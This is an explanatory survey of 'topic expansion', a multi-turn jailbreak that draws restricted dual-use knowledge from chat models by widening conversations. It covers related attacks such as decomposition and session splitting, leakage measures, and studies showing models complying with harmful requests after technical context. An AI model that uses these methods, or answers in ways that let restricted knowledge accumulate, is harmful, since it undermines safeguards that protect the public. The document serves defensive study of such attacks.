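# Topic expansion: how broadened conversations draw restricted technical knowledge from language models, and how to defend against it

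## What topic expansion is and how it differs from other multi-turn attacks

Topic expansion is a multi-turn jailbreak that draws restricted technical knowledge out of a chat model by widening the conversation. A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to produce content its safeguards should withhold, and a multi-turn jailbreak runs over several messages, each of which may look acceptable alone. In topic expansion, the user asks about the history, methods and people of neighboring fields, either before asking the restricted question or without ever asking it. The user collects any specialist details in the answers that bear on what the model would refuse to explain.

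Topic expansion matters most in dual-use fields, where the same knowledge can serve legitimate work or serious harm. Much of chemistry, microbiology and computer security is dual-use. Developers can't block these subjects entirely because students and specialists need them, so they restrict only part of each field. Topic expansion targets the permitted material closest to the restricted part.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

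A language model that has only learned to continue text does not consistently decline requests, so developers train it to do so afterwards. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training shifts the chat model towards answers that would rate well. When a request is harmful, the answer that rates well is a refusal, a reply that declines to give what the user asked for. The model learns this tendency from examples and has no written rule to look up, so it may either refuse or answer a request that resembles none of the examples.

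Because trained refusals sometimes fail, developers also add classifiers, separate models that score text as permitted or prohibited. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from the Claude developer Anthropic, describes one classifier that checks what the user sends and another that filters the answer while the model is still producing it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported that some exchanges looked harmless when a classifier scored only one side of them. Their replacement, an exchange classifier, scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Human testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older pair over 695,000 queries, and 2 in the exchange classifier over 226,000, a little under half the rate. Two cases are too few to estimate the ratio precisely. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, though the researchers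 think this difference matters little.

Monitoring is the remaining layer, and much of it happens after the conversation is over. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI lists its protections against cyber abuse as trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline abuse detection. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this layering defence-in-depth, meaning that if one safeguard fails, the others limit the damage. The layers can also affect one another. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra, the company can make the model refuse a broader range of dual-use subjects for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. The point at which topic expansion meets a refusal can therefore differ between users.

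### Why a conversation is harder to judge than a message

A harmful request sent on its own can be recognized from its wording, but one developed over a conversation may not be. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) writes the model's answer at turn *t* as *r*ₜ = M(*q*ₜ | *H*ₜ₋₁), where M is the model, *q*ₜ is the current message and *H*ₜ₋₁ is everything either side wrote before it. The same message can therefore get different answers after different histories. An attacker can use the early turns only to build up this history, without drawing any harmful answers, and a filter that inspects only *q*ₜ misses the history that changed the model's answer.

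Attack success rates depend on how researchers measure them. The rate is the share of attempts that a judge, either a person or a model, scores as fulfilling a harmful request. Zhang and colleagues gave the same attack outputs to different judges and got substantially different rates. Limits on turns and retries also changed the ranking of attacks. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a systematization of the research on multi-turn jailbreaks, used GPT-4o as judge and counted a score of 4 or higher on a five-point harmfulness scale as a success. *MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also used GPT-4o, but with a ten-point scale and a cut-off at 5. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations go wrong, does not directly compare published multi-turn rates because the studies also differ in their test questions, model versions and stopping rules.

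A further difficulty with topic expansion is how to define a successful attack. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if, at some turn *t* within the allowed number, the judge's score J(*O*ₜ, *T*) reaches a threshold τ. *T* is the target, meaning what the attacker wants, and *O*ₜ is the output being judged, which in the simplest case is the model's latest answer. In their experiments, a target counts as achieved when at least one answer reaches the threshold. If a conversation contains ten answers that each supply a tenth of what the attacker needs, none of them reaches τ, and the conversation is recorded as a failed attack. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence of safety against this kind of strategy.

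### A definition, and a name that is not standard

Researchers have not settled on the name "topic expansion". The nearest published definition comes from MUSE, a framework for automated attack and defence that Yan and colleagues released in September 2025. It draws on frame semantics, a linguistic theory that understanding a word means activating a network of related concepts, called its frame. The word "bread", for example, calls to mind flour, ovens and bakers. In a method they call intra-frame expansion, the attacker adds elements from the restricted request's frame to the dialogue, such as attributes, concepts and associated entities. This builds up the background that the target question needs while hiding the attacker's aim. Yan and colleagues call this the "topic expansion strategy" in passing when they discuss their results.

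Intra-frame expansion is similar to topic expansion but not identical. It stays within one frame, whereas a user who widens a conversation into neighbouring fields will often cross into others. The boundary between frames, such as bread and microbiology, is also hard to draw.

MUSE also measures something different from what it defines. After each turn, the researchers' program put the original restricted question to the model, with the widened conversation as context, and the judge scored the answer. The success rates show how much a prepared context weakens a refusal. They leave open whether the answers about neighbouring subjects would have given an attacker enough information by themselves, which is another way topic expansion could succeed. The program also mixed expansion with two other kinds of move, so its overall success rate can't be attributed to expansion alone.

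Other papers put the same behaviour under different headings. *TRACE* (2026) describes ActorAttack, a method from 2024, as building innocuous conversations around entities semantically linked to the target, which is very nearly expansion. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn attacks for testing models, puts "topic change" under multi-turn escalation, a category with 5,796 entries. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) sorts 48,339 jailbreak conversations by strategy, with 4,986 under gradual escalation, 2,095 under task decomposition and 253 under "context narrowing", where a harmless discussion ends in a demand to rework it into something harmful. A conversation that widened and then ended with such a demand would probably be counted as context narrowing, so the published counts don't show how common topic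 expansion is.

### One recipe, five strategies

To illustrate the differences with a harmless secret, suppose a bakery chain runs a chat assistant that will discuss anything about baking except the chain's ginger cake recipe.

| Strategy | What the user does | What a reader of the record would find |
|---|---|---|
| Topic expansion | Talks about the spice trade, the chemistry of raising agents, regional baking traditions and the founder's apprenticeship, and keeps the details that bear on the cake | A wide range of subjects, all of which happen to touch one cake |
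| Gradual escalation | Stays with the cake and seeks a little more precision each time, from its general character towards weights and timings | One subject and a steady direction |
| Decomposition | Cuts the recipe into parts, treats each part as a question of its own and combines the answers outside the model | Separate questions that fit together into a recipe |
| Role play | Seeks the recipe itself, in the character of someone entitled to it, such as a newly hired baker | The restricted request in plain view, with a claim about who is making it |
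| Splitting across sessions | Distributes the parts among separate conversations | Nothing of note in any one conversation |

Expansion and decomposition are the hardest of these attacks to tell apart because both produce a series of innocent-looking questions. In decomposition, the user starts with the restricted question and breaks it into parts, which requires knowing roughly what a recipe consists of, whereas in expansion the user starts with surrounding topics and may not know in advance which details will matter. If that is right, expansion should require less prior knowledge, but MUSE does not test this inference because its attacker was a language model that had the target question from the start. The formal treatment of decomposition concerns how much a set of permitted answers reveals, and the same question applies to expansion.

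In gradual escalation, the user moves towards the restricted information, whereas in topic expansion the user asks about the subjects around it and can do so for a long time without any message being more sensitive than the one before. Role play changes the apparent speaker or setting but not the content of the request. Yan and colleagues describe a corresponding technique, perspective-driven redirection, in which the user adopts a professional role such as safety inspector or educator. Splitting a task across sessions affects only where the messages are sent, so it can be combined with any of the other strategies. For example, a patient user could discuss spices in one conversation and raising agents in another.

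Many honest people also behave like the user in the first row of the table. An apprentice who has just learned that the cake recipe is off limits may well ask about raising agents out of curiosity. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), a benchmark of how well models recover from refusing harmless requests, simulated honest users sometimes respond to a refusal by moving to a related subtopic that still serves their legitimate purpose. Builders of detectors have to allow for such people. The training data described in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* include hard negatives, which are harmless conversations that resemble attacks, for instance because they are long or grow steadily more complex.

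### Where topic expansion falls in the taxonomy of Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt so far to classify multi-turn attacks. They finished their literature search on 10 August 2026 and coded 45 attack methods, which they sort by where the attacker organizes the harmful intent. They find four such places.

In dialogue escalation, the attacker's intent lies in the content of the messages, which shape the context so that a later request seems natural. In strategy refinement, the attacker typically keeps the target fixed and controls the route towards it, often by revising the plan as answers come in. In trajectory branching, the attacker runs several related conversations and uses what happens in one to guide the others. In session splitting, the attacker divides the target among isolated sessions and combines the outputs elsewhere. A method can have several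 of these labels. Assigning the labels takes some judgement, since two reviewers working independently agreed on 40 of the 45 methods and settled the other five by discussion.

Li and colleagues then ask how much a safeguard must observe before the intent becomes visible. They distinguish three observation scopes. At turn level the safeguard inspects the current message or answer, at session level it has the full history of one conversation, and at cross-session level it can link several conversations or branches. They also distinguish the deployed safeguard, which they call the monitor, from the judge. This matters for topic expansion because the judge receives the target *T* and checks an output against it, while the monitor must infer from the conversation what the target might be, if there is one.

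MUSE is not among the 45 methods, so the place of topic expansion in this scheme has to be inferred. The closest relative that Li and colleagues coded is ActorAttack, which they label as dialogue escalation together with strategy refinement, confined to one conversation and visible at session level. By the same reasoning, topic expansion belongs under dialogue escalation, also at session level. The label is slightly misleading because expansion need not escalate, but the category covers any attack that shapes context through the content of messages, including decomposition within a single conversation, which is one of its subtypes.

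The classification changes when topic expansion is combined with another technique. MUSE uses tree search to explore many possible conversations and chooses later moves based on the ones that succeed, so it would probably count as trajectory branching and require cross-session scope. A user who spread the expansion over several chats would be splitting sessions, which also requires cross-session scope. Li and colleagues support their account of dialogue escalation and strategy refinement with controlled experiments. They found no implementations of branching or splitting suitable for such tests, so they base their claims about scope in those cases on analysis of how the attacks work.

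Even in the simple case, a monitor needs to review at least the whole session. A monitor that read the bakery assistant's full transcript would still find only a person who talked about spices, raising agents and the founder's apprenticeship. Li and colleagues suggest that a monitor could update its risk estimate every turn and increase review once the accumulated evidence passes a threshold. But when a user broadens the conversation and never asks for the recipe, much of that evidence could equally come from an apprentice baker.

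## How acceptable answers add up to restricted knowledge

An attentive reader may be able to work out part of the recipe from the bakery assistant's transcript, even if it contains no sentence that a safeguard should have blocked. In this process, called accumulation, the user learns something restricted by combining answers that are each acceptable alone, so it can happen even when no refusal fails.

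*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of the idea, called Mosaic Prompts. The paper defines censorship as any method a provider uses to restrict a model's inputs or outputs to a permitted set of strings. A user who knows how a forbidden text is put together can request its parts in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards. Each part is permitted, so even a filter that classifies every string correctly lets them all through. The paper concludes that providers should treat misuse as a computer security problem and manage it with tools such as access controls and user monitoring, because a better classifier would not solve it.

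### Attackers who need an output and attackers who need to learn

A year later, several of the same researchers proposed a way to measure what such a user gains. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), Glukhov, Han and colleagues distinguish security adversaries from inferential adversaries. A security adversary wants the model to produce a forbidden output. Each prompt *q* has a set *T*<sub>q</sub> of impermissible outputs, and the attacker scores 1 if the model's answer is in that set and 0 otherwise. An inferential adversary wants to know the answer to a restricted question, and succeeds by becoming more confident in the correct answer, even if the model never produces a forbidden output.

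A model that never produces anything in *T*<sub>q</sub> is completely safe from security adversaries but may still reveal a great deal to an inferential adversary. Most jailbreak research, including the attack success rates discussed earlier, measures only the first kind of safety. Glukhov and colleagues count gradual escalation as a security attack because it ends with the model producing something that an output filter could catch. Topic expansion can be a security attack, if the user eventually asks for the recipe, or an inferential one, if the user only collects information from the broader conversation. The success rates in MUSE cover only users who ask for the recipe.

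Privacy researchers faced the same problem earlier. Organisations used to remove names from a dataset before releasing it, but others could still identify individuals from unusual combinations of the remaining details, sometimes using outside information. Differential privacy, a mathematical framework from 2006, instead limits how much any one person's data can change a published result, usually by adding noise. Glukhov and colleagues want AI safety to make a similar change, from checking each answer separately to limiting what all the answers reveal together.

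Readers can infer a secret from text that never states it. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) showed this in a harmless experiment that gave a model a secret word, told it not to reveal the word, and had it write a short story. The word never appeared in any story, yet the paper measured leakage of up to 79%. One model told to hide the word "patience" wrote about a furious day trader demolishing furniture. In that experiment the model's choice of theme leaked the secret, whereas in topic expansion the facts in the answers would leak it. A filter that searches for the secret itself would find nothing in either case.

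### A formula for leakage

To measure learning, Glukhov and colleagues compare the attacker's belief before and after the conversation. Let *p*<sub>before</sub> be the probability that the attacker assigns to the correct answer at the start, and *p*<sub>after</sub> the probability after reading the model's answers. Impermissible information leakage is then

leakage = *p*<sub>after</sub> × log(*p*<sub>after</sub> / *p*<sub>before</sub>)

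The fraction inside the logarithm is how many times more probable the correct answer has become. Taking the logarithm makes successive gains add up, so two doublings count twice as much as one. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one doubling is about 0.69 nats.

Multiplying the logarithm by the attacker's final belief keeps the score low when that belief is still very small. Suppose one attacker's belief in the answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and another's from 0.001 to 0.009. Both have become nine times more confident, so the logarithm alone gives each about 2.20 nats. But the first attacker now almost knows the answer, while the second still thinks it very unlikely. With the multiplier, the first scores about 1.98 nats and the second about 0.02.

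The score counts only movement towards the correct answer as leakage. If the model's answers mislead an attacker, lowering their confidence in the correct answer from 0.5 to 0.1, the score is about −0.16. Mutual information, the standard measure behind the formula, would count growing confidence in a wrong answer as information gained. Glukhov and colleagues leave this out because a provider has no reason to prevent it. The score also depends on what the reader already knows, so the same transcript can leak a lot to one person and very little to another. A specialist who moves from 0.9 to 0.99 gains only about 0.09 nats.

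### The secret of a sauce

A fictional company, Larkfield, sells a brown sauce and keeps its souring ingredient secret. Its chat assistant will discuss anything else. A rival cook has a list of 16 plausible ingredients, including the correct one, tamarind, and considers them equally likely. The cook asks the assistant about related subjects, and each answer happens to rule out half of the ingredients still on the list.

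| Subject of the permitted answer | Ingredients left | Probability of tamarind | Leakage since the start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 16 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| The founder's years in a spice port | 8 | 0.125 | 0.09 |
| Why fruit pulps darken a sauce | 4 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Larkfield products for people who avoid citrus | 2 | 0.5 | 1.04 |
| The months when the factory takes its main deliveries | 1 | 1 | 2.77 |

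If the cook had read any one of these answers alone, the list would have gone from 16 to 8 and the leakage would have been 0.09 nats. A safeguard that scored each answer separately and allowed up to 0.1 nats would therefore have passed all four. Together they leak 2.77 nats, eight times the sum of their separate scores. The answer about deliveries seems to do the most damage only because it came last. If the cook had asked about deliveries first and the founder last, the founder's biography would have narrowed the list to one.

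Some answers reveal restricted information only when combined. For example, the assistant might mention in one conversation that the sauce and Larkfield's chutney share a souring ingredient, and in another that the chutney contains tamarind. Together, these remarks identify the souring ingredient in the sauce.

Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit on this kind of build-up. If a safeguard keeps the expected leakage of any single exchange to at most ε, the expected leakage of *k* separate exchanges is at most *k*ε plus a term for the dependence between answers, which covers pairs like the two remarks about chutney. The limit applies to an average over all the answers the model might have given. The cook's four answers are one lucky outcome, so together they can leak more than four times what one of them leaks. A provider could in principle enforce such a limit by randomly withholding some answers,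 but the researchers also prove that this makes the model less useful to honest users.

A lower leakage rate slows an attacker down but may not stop them. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) measures leakage as the average number of bits that one query reveals about what the attacker wants to know. It shows that an attacker who wants an error rate of δ needs at least log(1/δ)/*I* queries, where *I* is the leakage per query. For an error rate of 1%, that is at least 7 queries at one bit each, or 67 at a tenth of a bit. Questions about neighbouring subjects probably leak less than questions tailored to the target, so topic expansion would probably need longer conversations than decomposition.

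The sauce example is also simpler than most real cases because the company's secret is a single fact. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) treats a similar case as a game. The adversary first studies how a public model's answers vary with its context, the text it has been given to work with, and then asks a limited number of questions of a deployment that holds the secret. Most restricted technical knowledge comes from the model's training rather than its context, and consists of many facts and the relations between them.

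### The 2024 experiment

No published experiment has measured leakage from topic expansion itself. The closest evidence is Glukhov and colleagues' test of their measure with a decomposition attack, but the attacker in that test knew the target question from the start.

In the experiment, a small attacker language model received a restricted question and wrote three sub-questions. A larger victim model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, answered them, and the attacker recorded anything relevant to the restricted question. The attacker then wrote three more sub-questions based on its notes and, after the victim answered those, chose an answer to the original question. The researchers ran this six-exchange attack five times per question. They used two attacker models, Mistral-7B-Instruct, which they describe as lacking safety training, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had safety training.

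The questions came from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as stand-ins for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Multiple-choice questions suit the formula because researchers can read off the probability a model assigns to each option. The researchers kept only the questions that the guard model Llama-Guard-3-8B classified as unsafe, which left 35 in biology and 64 in chemistry. The same guard model then screened every sub-question and answer, and a second, smaller model screened the inputs for jailbreaks. The researchers also skipped questions where the attacker model was already almost sure of one option.

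For comparison, they adapted PAIR, a 2023 jailbreak method in which an attacker model keeps rewriting a prompt until the target model complies. The table gives the average leakage with its standard error, and the *p*-value for the difference between the two methods.

| Attacker model | Subject | Decomposition | PAIR | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Biology | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.034 |
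| Mistral-7B | Chemistry | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 0.317 |
| Llama-8B | Biology | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.0055 |
| Llama-8B | Chemistry | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.0004 |

Decomposition leaked more on average in all four comparisons, but with the Mistral attacker the difference in chemistry was not statistically significant and could easily have arisen by chance. An attacker that initially considered four options equally likely would score 0.95 by raising its probability for the correct one to about 0.81, and 0.43 by raising it to about 0.55. These conversions only illustrate the scale, because not all the attackers started with equal probabilities.

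Decomposition seldom triggered the filters. With the Mistral attacker, they flagged it about 0.3 times per attack in both biology and chemistry, compared with 1.15 times for PAIR in biology and 2.07 in chemistry. With the Llama attacker, they flagged decomposition 0.03 times per attack in biology and 0.11 in chemistry. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that decomposition did better because the attacker could learn something from every exchange. PAIR had to find a prompt that both passed the filters and got a clear answer to a question they were meant to block.

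Limiting PAIR to six exchanges may have been unfair, since its inventors presented it as a way to jailbreak a model in twenty queries. The researchers also compared the attacker's final belief with its belief before the attack, so some of the gain may come from the attacker thinking the question through in steps, which it could have done without the victim. The filters screened each exchange separately, so the results offer little evidence about a safeguard that could read all six sub-questions together. The models and filters tested were from 2024.

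### Combining models that are each safe

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested whether splitting up a harmful task was enough by itself to get it completed. They observed that many harmful tasks have a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. A capable model with good refusals will do the first part, and a weaker model with poor refusals can often do the second. Neither could have completed the task alone, because the strong model refuses and the weak one lacks the skill.

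On one coding task, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded in 43% of attempts, while neither model alone got much above 3%. The 3% includes attempts where the weaker model split up the task and did every part itself. On this task at least, the gain came from the stronger model's help, not from the splitting.

The size of the gain depended heavily on the weaker model. Mistral 7B succeeded in 24% of attempts alone and 50% with help, whereas Llama 2 13B reached only 4% with its best partner. GPT-4 judged the results and another model wrote the tasks. The researchers acknowledge both as limitations, but say expert grading of some 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. They also expect the problem to grow as the weaker models and their partners improve.

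In this experiment the strong model contributed skilled work, whereas accumulation in the narrower sense involves facts, but the consequence for testing is similar. A developer can test a model alone, find that it never produces anything harmful, and still release something that makes another model more dangerous. The risk may also grow later without any change to the tested model, because someone else has released a better model to combine with it.

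### Better answers to harmless questions

It is harder to tell whether more capable models leak more, because developers usually improve their safeguards at the same time. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) approach this question in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* through "compositional safety risk", their term for the probability that separately acceptable answers become unsafe when combined. Their harmless example is a person who asks about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration in three unrelated chats and then builds a robot.

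They prove a theorem about this risk. Let *R* be the risk with the model as deployed, and *R*\* the risk if every answer came from the ideal distribution that the model's training data imply. With *k* sub-questions drawn from the same distribution,

|*R* − *R*\*| ≤ √(*k*Δ/2)

where Δ is the excess loss, a measure in nats of how far the model's answers are from the ideal. Larger models generally have a smaller excess loss, so their risk must lie closer to *R*\*. If the training data contain the scattered pieces of something dangerous, *R*\* may be high and a better model will tend to approach it. If the pieces are missing, nothing in the theorem makes the risk rise.

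The theorem is more useful for explaining a tendency than for estimating its size. With five sub-questions, the right-hand side reaches 1 when Δ reaches 0.4 nats. From there on the bound is uninformative, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Δ covers a whole answer, so an excess of 0.01 nats per token (a word fragment, the unit in which a model writes) would add up to 3 nats over 300 tokens.

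Liao and colleagues also ran a test with 600 harmful goals. The same model, with its refusals removed, split each goal into five neutral-looking sub-questions and later combined the answers. The researchers varied only the model that answered, and four judge models compared the combined results in pairs. Within both the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, larger models could give answers that the judges found more useful for the harmful goal. Size explained less of the difference between families. DeepSeek-Chat did comparatively little harm and refused 11% of the sub-questions outright, more than any other model tested.

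GPT-5.2 refused outright in 1.8% of cases and partially refused in 19%, the highest partial refusal rate of any model tested. It was still among the more harmful models in the paired comparisons. A partial refusal can be a poor defence against accumulation, because the attacker keeps any information that comes with it. If Larkfield's assistant declines to name the souring ingredient but adds that it is an imported fruit pulp, the cook can still rule out most of the ingredients on the list.

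These judgements are relative, and the judges sometimes disagreed. Liao and colleagues say experts would need to review the outputs before anyone used the scores as evidence of real harmful capability. They also have no estimate of how often people carry out such attacks.

### What a multiple-choice gain leaves out

The evidence for accumulation comes largely from attackers choosing among options or from models judging text. Choosing among four options is easier than answering an open question, because the options show the attacker what to look for and a single clue may eliminate three of them. Someone who picks tamarind from a list also can't necessarily make the sauce. They would still need the other ingredients, the quantities, the order of the steps and some idea of what to do when a batch goes wrong.

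The WMDP questions were also deliberately written about the "precursors, neighbors, and components" of dangerous information, rather than the dangerous information itself, so that the set could be published. This makes the benchmark rather well suited to studying topic expansion, which uses neighbouring subjects, but a correct answer is only a sign that a model may know something more dangerous.

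Models can sometimes answer such questions through shortcuts in the wording, without the relevant knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes questions like this in the biology part and offers a cleaner subset of 868. Shortcuts matter less for a leakage score than for ordinary accuracy, because the attacker could also use them before the conversation, so the starting belief already includes most of their effect.

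In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) put WMDP questions to two small models, with and without the answer options. The models often refused the open versions but almost never refused to pick a letter, and they were about as accurate on questions they had refused as on the others. Multiple-choice scores therefore mainly measure knowledge and are weak evidence of whether a model's safeguards would act. In Glukhov and colleagues' experiment, the attacker chose the letter, while the victim received sub-questions through its filters. Their score is a reasonable measure of what the attacker learned, but not of how often the victim's refusals failed.

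### Who chooses and combines the pieces

Accumulation also takes some expertise on the attacker's side. The 2023 argument about Mosaic Prompts was explicitly about knowledgeable attackers who understand how the pieces fit together, though Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues add that a user might get this structure from the model too. In the later experiments, a language model did most of the planning. The attacker models of 2024 were given the target question and worked examples of how to split a problem and combine the answers, and Liao and colleagues used a dedicated model for both splitting and combining. These results suggest that a human novice could delegate much of the work, but they are not evidence that a novice could do it unaided.

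Studies with human participants have had mixed results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with access to several models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the participants were failing to get, or to recognise, the best answers available. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a laboratory trial, also found that novices had difficulty getting accurate, task-specific answers, even though the models ran without safety classifiers.

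This difficulty is probably greater in topic expansion than in decomposition, because the user has to notice which of many details matter. The four answers in the example helped the cook only because the cook already had a list of 16 ingredients and knew when each was in season, and so could use a remark about delivery months.

A novice could ask the assistant which of its remarks bear on the secret ingredient, but that question is much closer to the restricted one, so a safeguard could recognise it. If the novice instead gives the notes to a second model outside the conversation, that model can look for the connection without the assistant's provider ever seeing the question.

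## Why technical context makes refusals less reliable

A long technical conversation lets a user accumulate details, and it can also make the assistant less likely to refuse when the user finally asks the restricted question. Suppose the rival cook spends an hour discussing fruit acids, preserves and the spice trade with Larkfield's assistant, and then asks which ingredient makes the sauce sour. The assistant might have refused this question at the start of the conversation but answer it now.

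This can happen because a chat model processes the conversation as one sequence of tokens, from left to right. For each token it computes a representation, a long list of numbers that depends on that token and the ones before it. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) explains that text placed before a request can therefore change the representations of the request's own tokens, but text placed after it can't. The cook's question has a different representation after an hour of conversation about fruit acids than after a greeting, and whether the model refuses depends partly on that representation.

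Developers want context to affect refusals to some extent, because many dual-use requests are ambiguous without it. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes a small test of Qwen2.5-1.5B on 24 such requests, each written with no context, with an innocent context and with a harmful one. In a request about getting into a locked phone, the phone was the user's own in the innocent version and a former partner's in the harmful version. The model refused 15 requests with no context, 8 with an innocent context and 17 with a harmful one, so the innocent context made far more difference.

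The test was exploratory and used one very small model. It also gave the model a stated purpose, which a user can invent. Topic expansion doesn't have to include any claim about purpose, so it matters more here whether technical material has a similar effect.

### A research abstract before a harmful request

The most direct evidence comes from Hung, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Gray Zone*. They chose one harmful request in each of eight categories: chemical weapons, software exploits, virus synthesis, counterfeiting, organ trafficking, child safety, misinformation and fraud. For each category, they took the abstract of a research paper on a related subject, such as synthetic chemistry for chemical weapons. An automated user presented the abstract, discussed it briefly with the model and then introduced the harmful request.

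The researchers paired every abstract with every request, which gave 64 combinations for each of three models. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored the answers from 0 to 1, where 0.2 or below means a complete refusal and 0.8 or above means full compliance. Each result is the average of three runs with different random seeds.

Matched pairs generally scored higher than mismatched ones. Hung and colleagues call this vertical unlocking, meaning that context from a specialist field weakens a model's safeguards mainly against harmful requests in the same field. The averages in the table below come from the individual scores in the paper's heatmaps.

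| Model | Matched pairs, average of 8 | Mismatched pairs, average of 56 | Chemical weapons, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

The gap between matched and mismatched pairs is similar on all three models, between 0.25 and 0.32, even though Gemini 3 Pro was much more resistant overall. With a matched abstract, Llama-4-Scout complied fully with the chemical-weapons request and Claude Sonnet 3.7 came close to full compliance, but Gemini 3 Pro gave a much less harmful answer.

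These scores measure the models' own refusals, not the protection of a complete product. Hung and colleagues left GPT-5 and the Claude 4.5 series out of this part of the study because classifiers screening those models' input were triggered by some of the abstracts, including virology literature, and the researchers got empty responses. Such classifiers can stop the context from reaching the model, but they also stop a virologist who wants to discuss a published paper.

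### Reading the heatmaps

The heatmaps list the same eight categories on both axes but don't label which axis is the request and which is the abstract. For a pair such as chemistry and virology, readers therefore can't tell which category the request came from. Matched pairs lie on the diagonal, so they aren't affected.

Judging by the scores, the columns are probably requests. On Gemini 3 Pro, the mismatched scores in the chemical-weapons column all lie between 0.06 and 0.14, while those in the fraud column lie between 0.34 and 0.62. If columns are requests, the model is stricter about chemical weapons than lottery scams, whatever abstract comes first. It is much harder to believe that columns are abstracts, because then a chemistry abstract would make the model refuse almost everything, including the lottery scam, and a fraud abstract would loosen its refusals on every subject.

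The layout, however, suggests that rows are requests. Beside each heatmap, a bar chart shows results for a single extra abstract, which the researchers used with all eight requests. Each bar must therefore represent a request, and the bars line up with the rows. The discussion below still treats columns as requests and notes where the other reading would change the result.

On that reading, the matched abstract produced the highest score, or tied for it, in 16 of 24 cases, compared with 13 on the other reading. If all eight abstracts were equally effective, this would happen about 3 times. Vertical unlocking is therefore a real tendency in these results, but there are many exceptions. The matched abstract for the misinformation request was the least effective on both Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, with scores of 0.14 and 0.20. On Gemini 3 Pro, the fraud abstract scored higher on the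 counterfeiting request than the counterfeiting abstract did, 0.58 against 0.32. On Llama-4-Scout, the organ trafficking abstract outscored the matched one on four of the seven other requests.

### Chemistry and virology as neighbours

The pairs that combine chemistry with virology are the study's closest test of topic expansion. The table compares them with the matched pairs and with the average for the six remaining abstracts.

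| Request | Abstract | Llama-4-Scout | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Chemistry | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Chemical weapons | Virology | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Chemical weapons | Other six, average | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Virus synthesis | Virology | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Virus synthesis | Chemistry | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Virus synthesis | Other six, average | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.22 |

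An abstract from the neighbouring field was less effective than the matched abstract in all six comparisons, but more effective than the average of the other six abstracts in five of them. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, which refused the chemical-weapons request about as firmly after the virology abstract as after an unrelated one. If the rows are requests, the two sets of neighbouring scores swap. The neighbouring abstract is still more effective than the average of the others in five of the six comparisons, but in one of those five it is also more effective than the matched abstract.

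This is weak evidence that a conversation in an adjacent field can weaken a refusal, because each field is represented by one abstract and one request, and a peculiarity of either could explain the result. Closeness of subject also doesn't explain everything, since the abstract for organ trafficking was more effective than the neighbouring one in four of the six comparisons.

An abstract does not have to match a request's subject closely to weaken a refusal. The extra abstract in the bar charts came from a field outside the eight categories, yet it averaged 0.84 on Llama-4-Scout, 0.95 on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.88 on Gemini 3 Pro, higher than the matched abstracts on every model. Hung and colleagues call this general unlocking. They suggest that the field's literature discusses many kinds of threats, so models have learned to associate it with all of them.

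### What the scores can't separate

The heatmaps show that some contexts weaken refusals more than others. They don't show how much any context weakens refusals compared with none, because they contain no scores for the same requests without an abstract. Mismatched pairs averaged 0.50 on Llama-4-Scout, which could mean that almost any academic abstract weakens refusals or that the model answers many of these requests without one.

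The scale also combines whether the model refuses with how specific its answer is. Greater compliance and more specific answers would both matter to an attacker, but only greater compliance is a failure of refusal. The chemical vocabulary in a chemistry abstract might lead to a more detailed answer from a model that would have complied anyway. Similarly, after an hour on fruit acids, Larkfield's assistant might be no more willing to discuss the sauce, but any hint it gave would probably use more exact terms.

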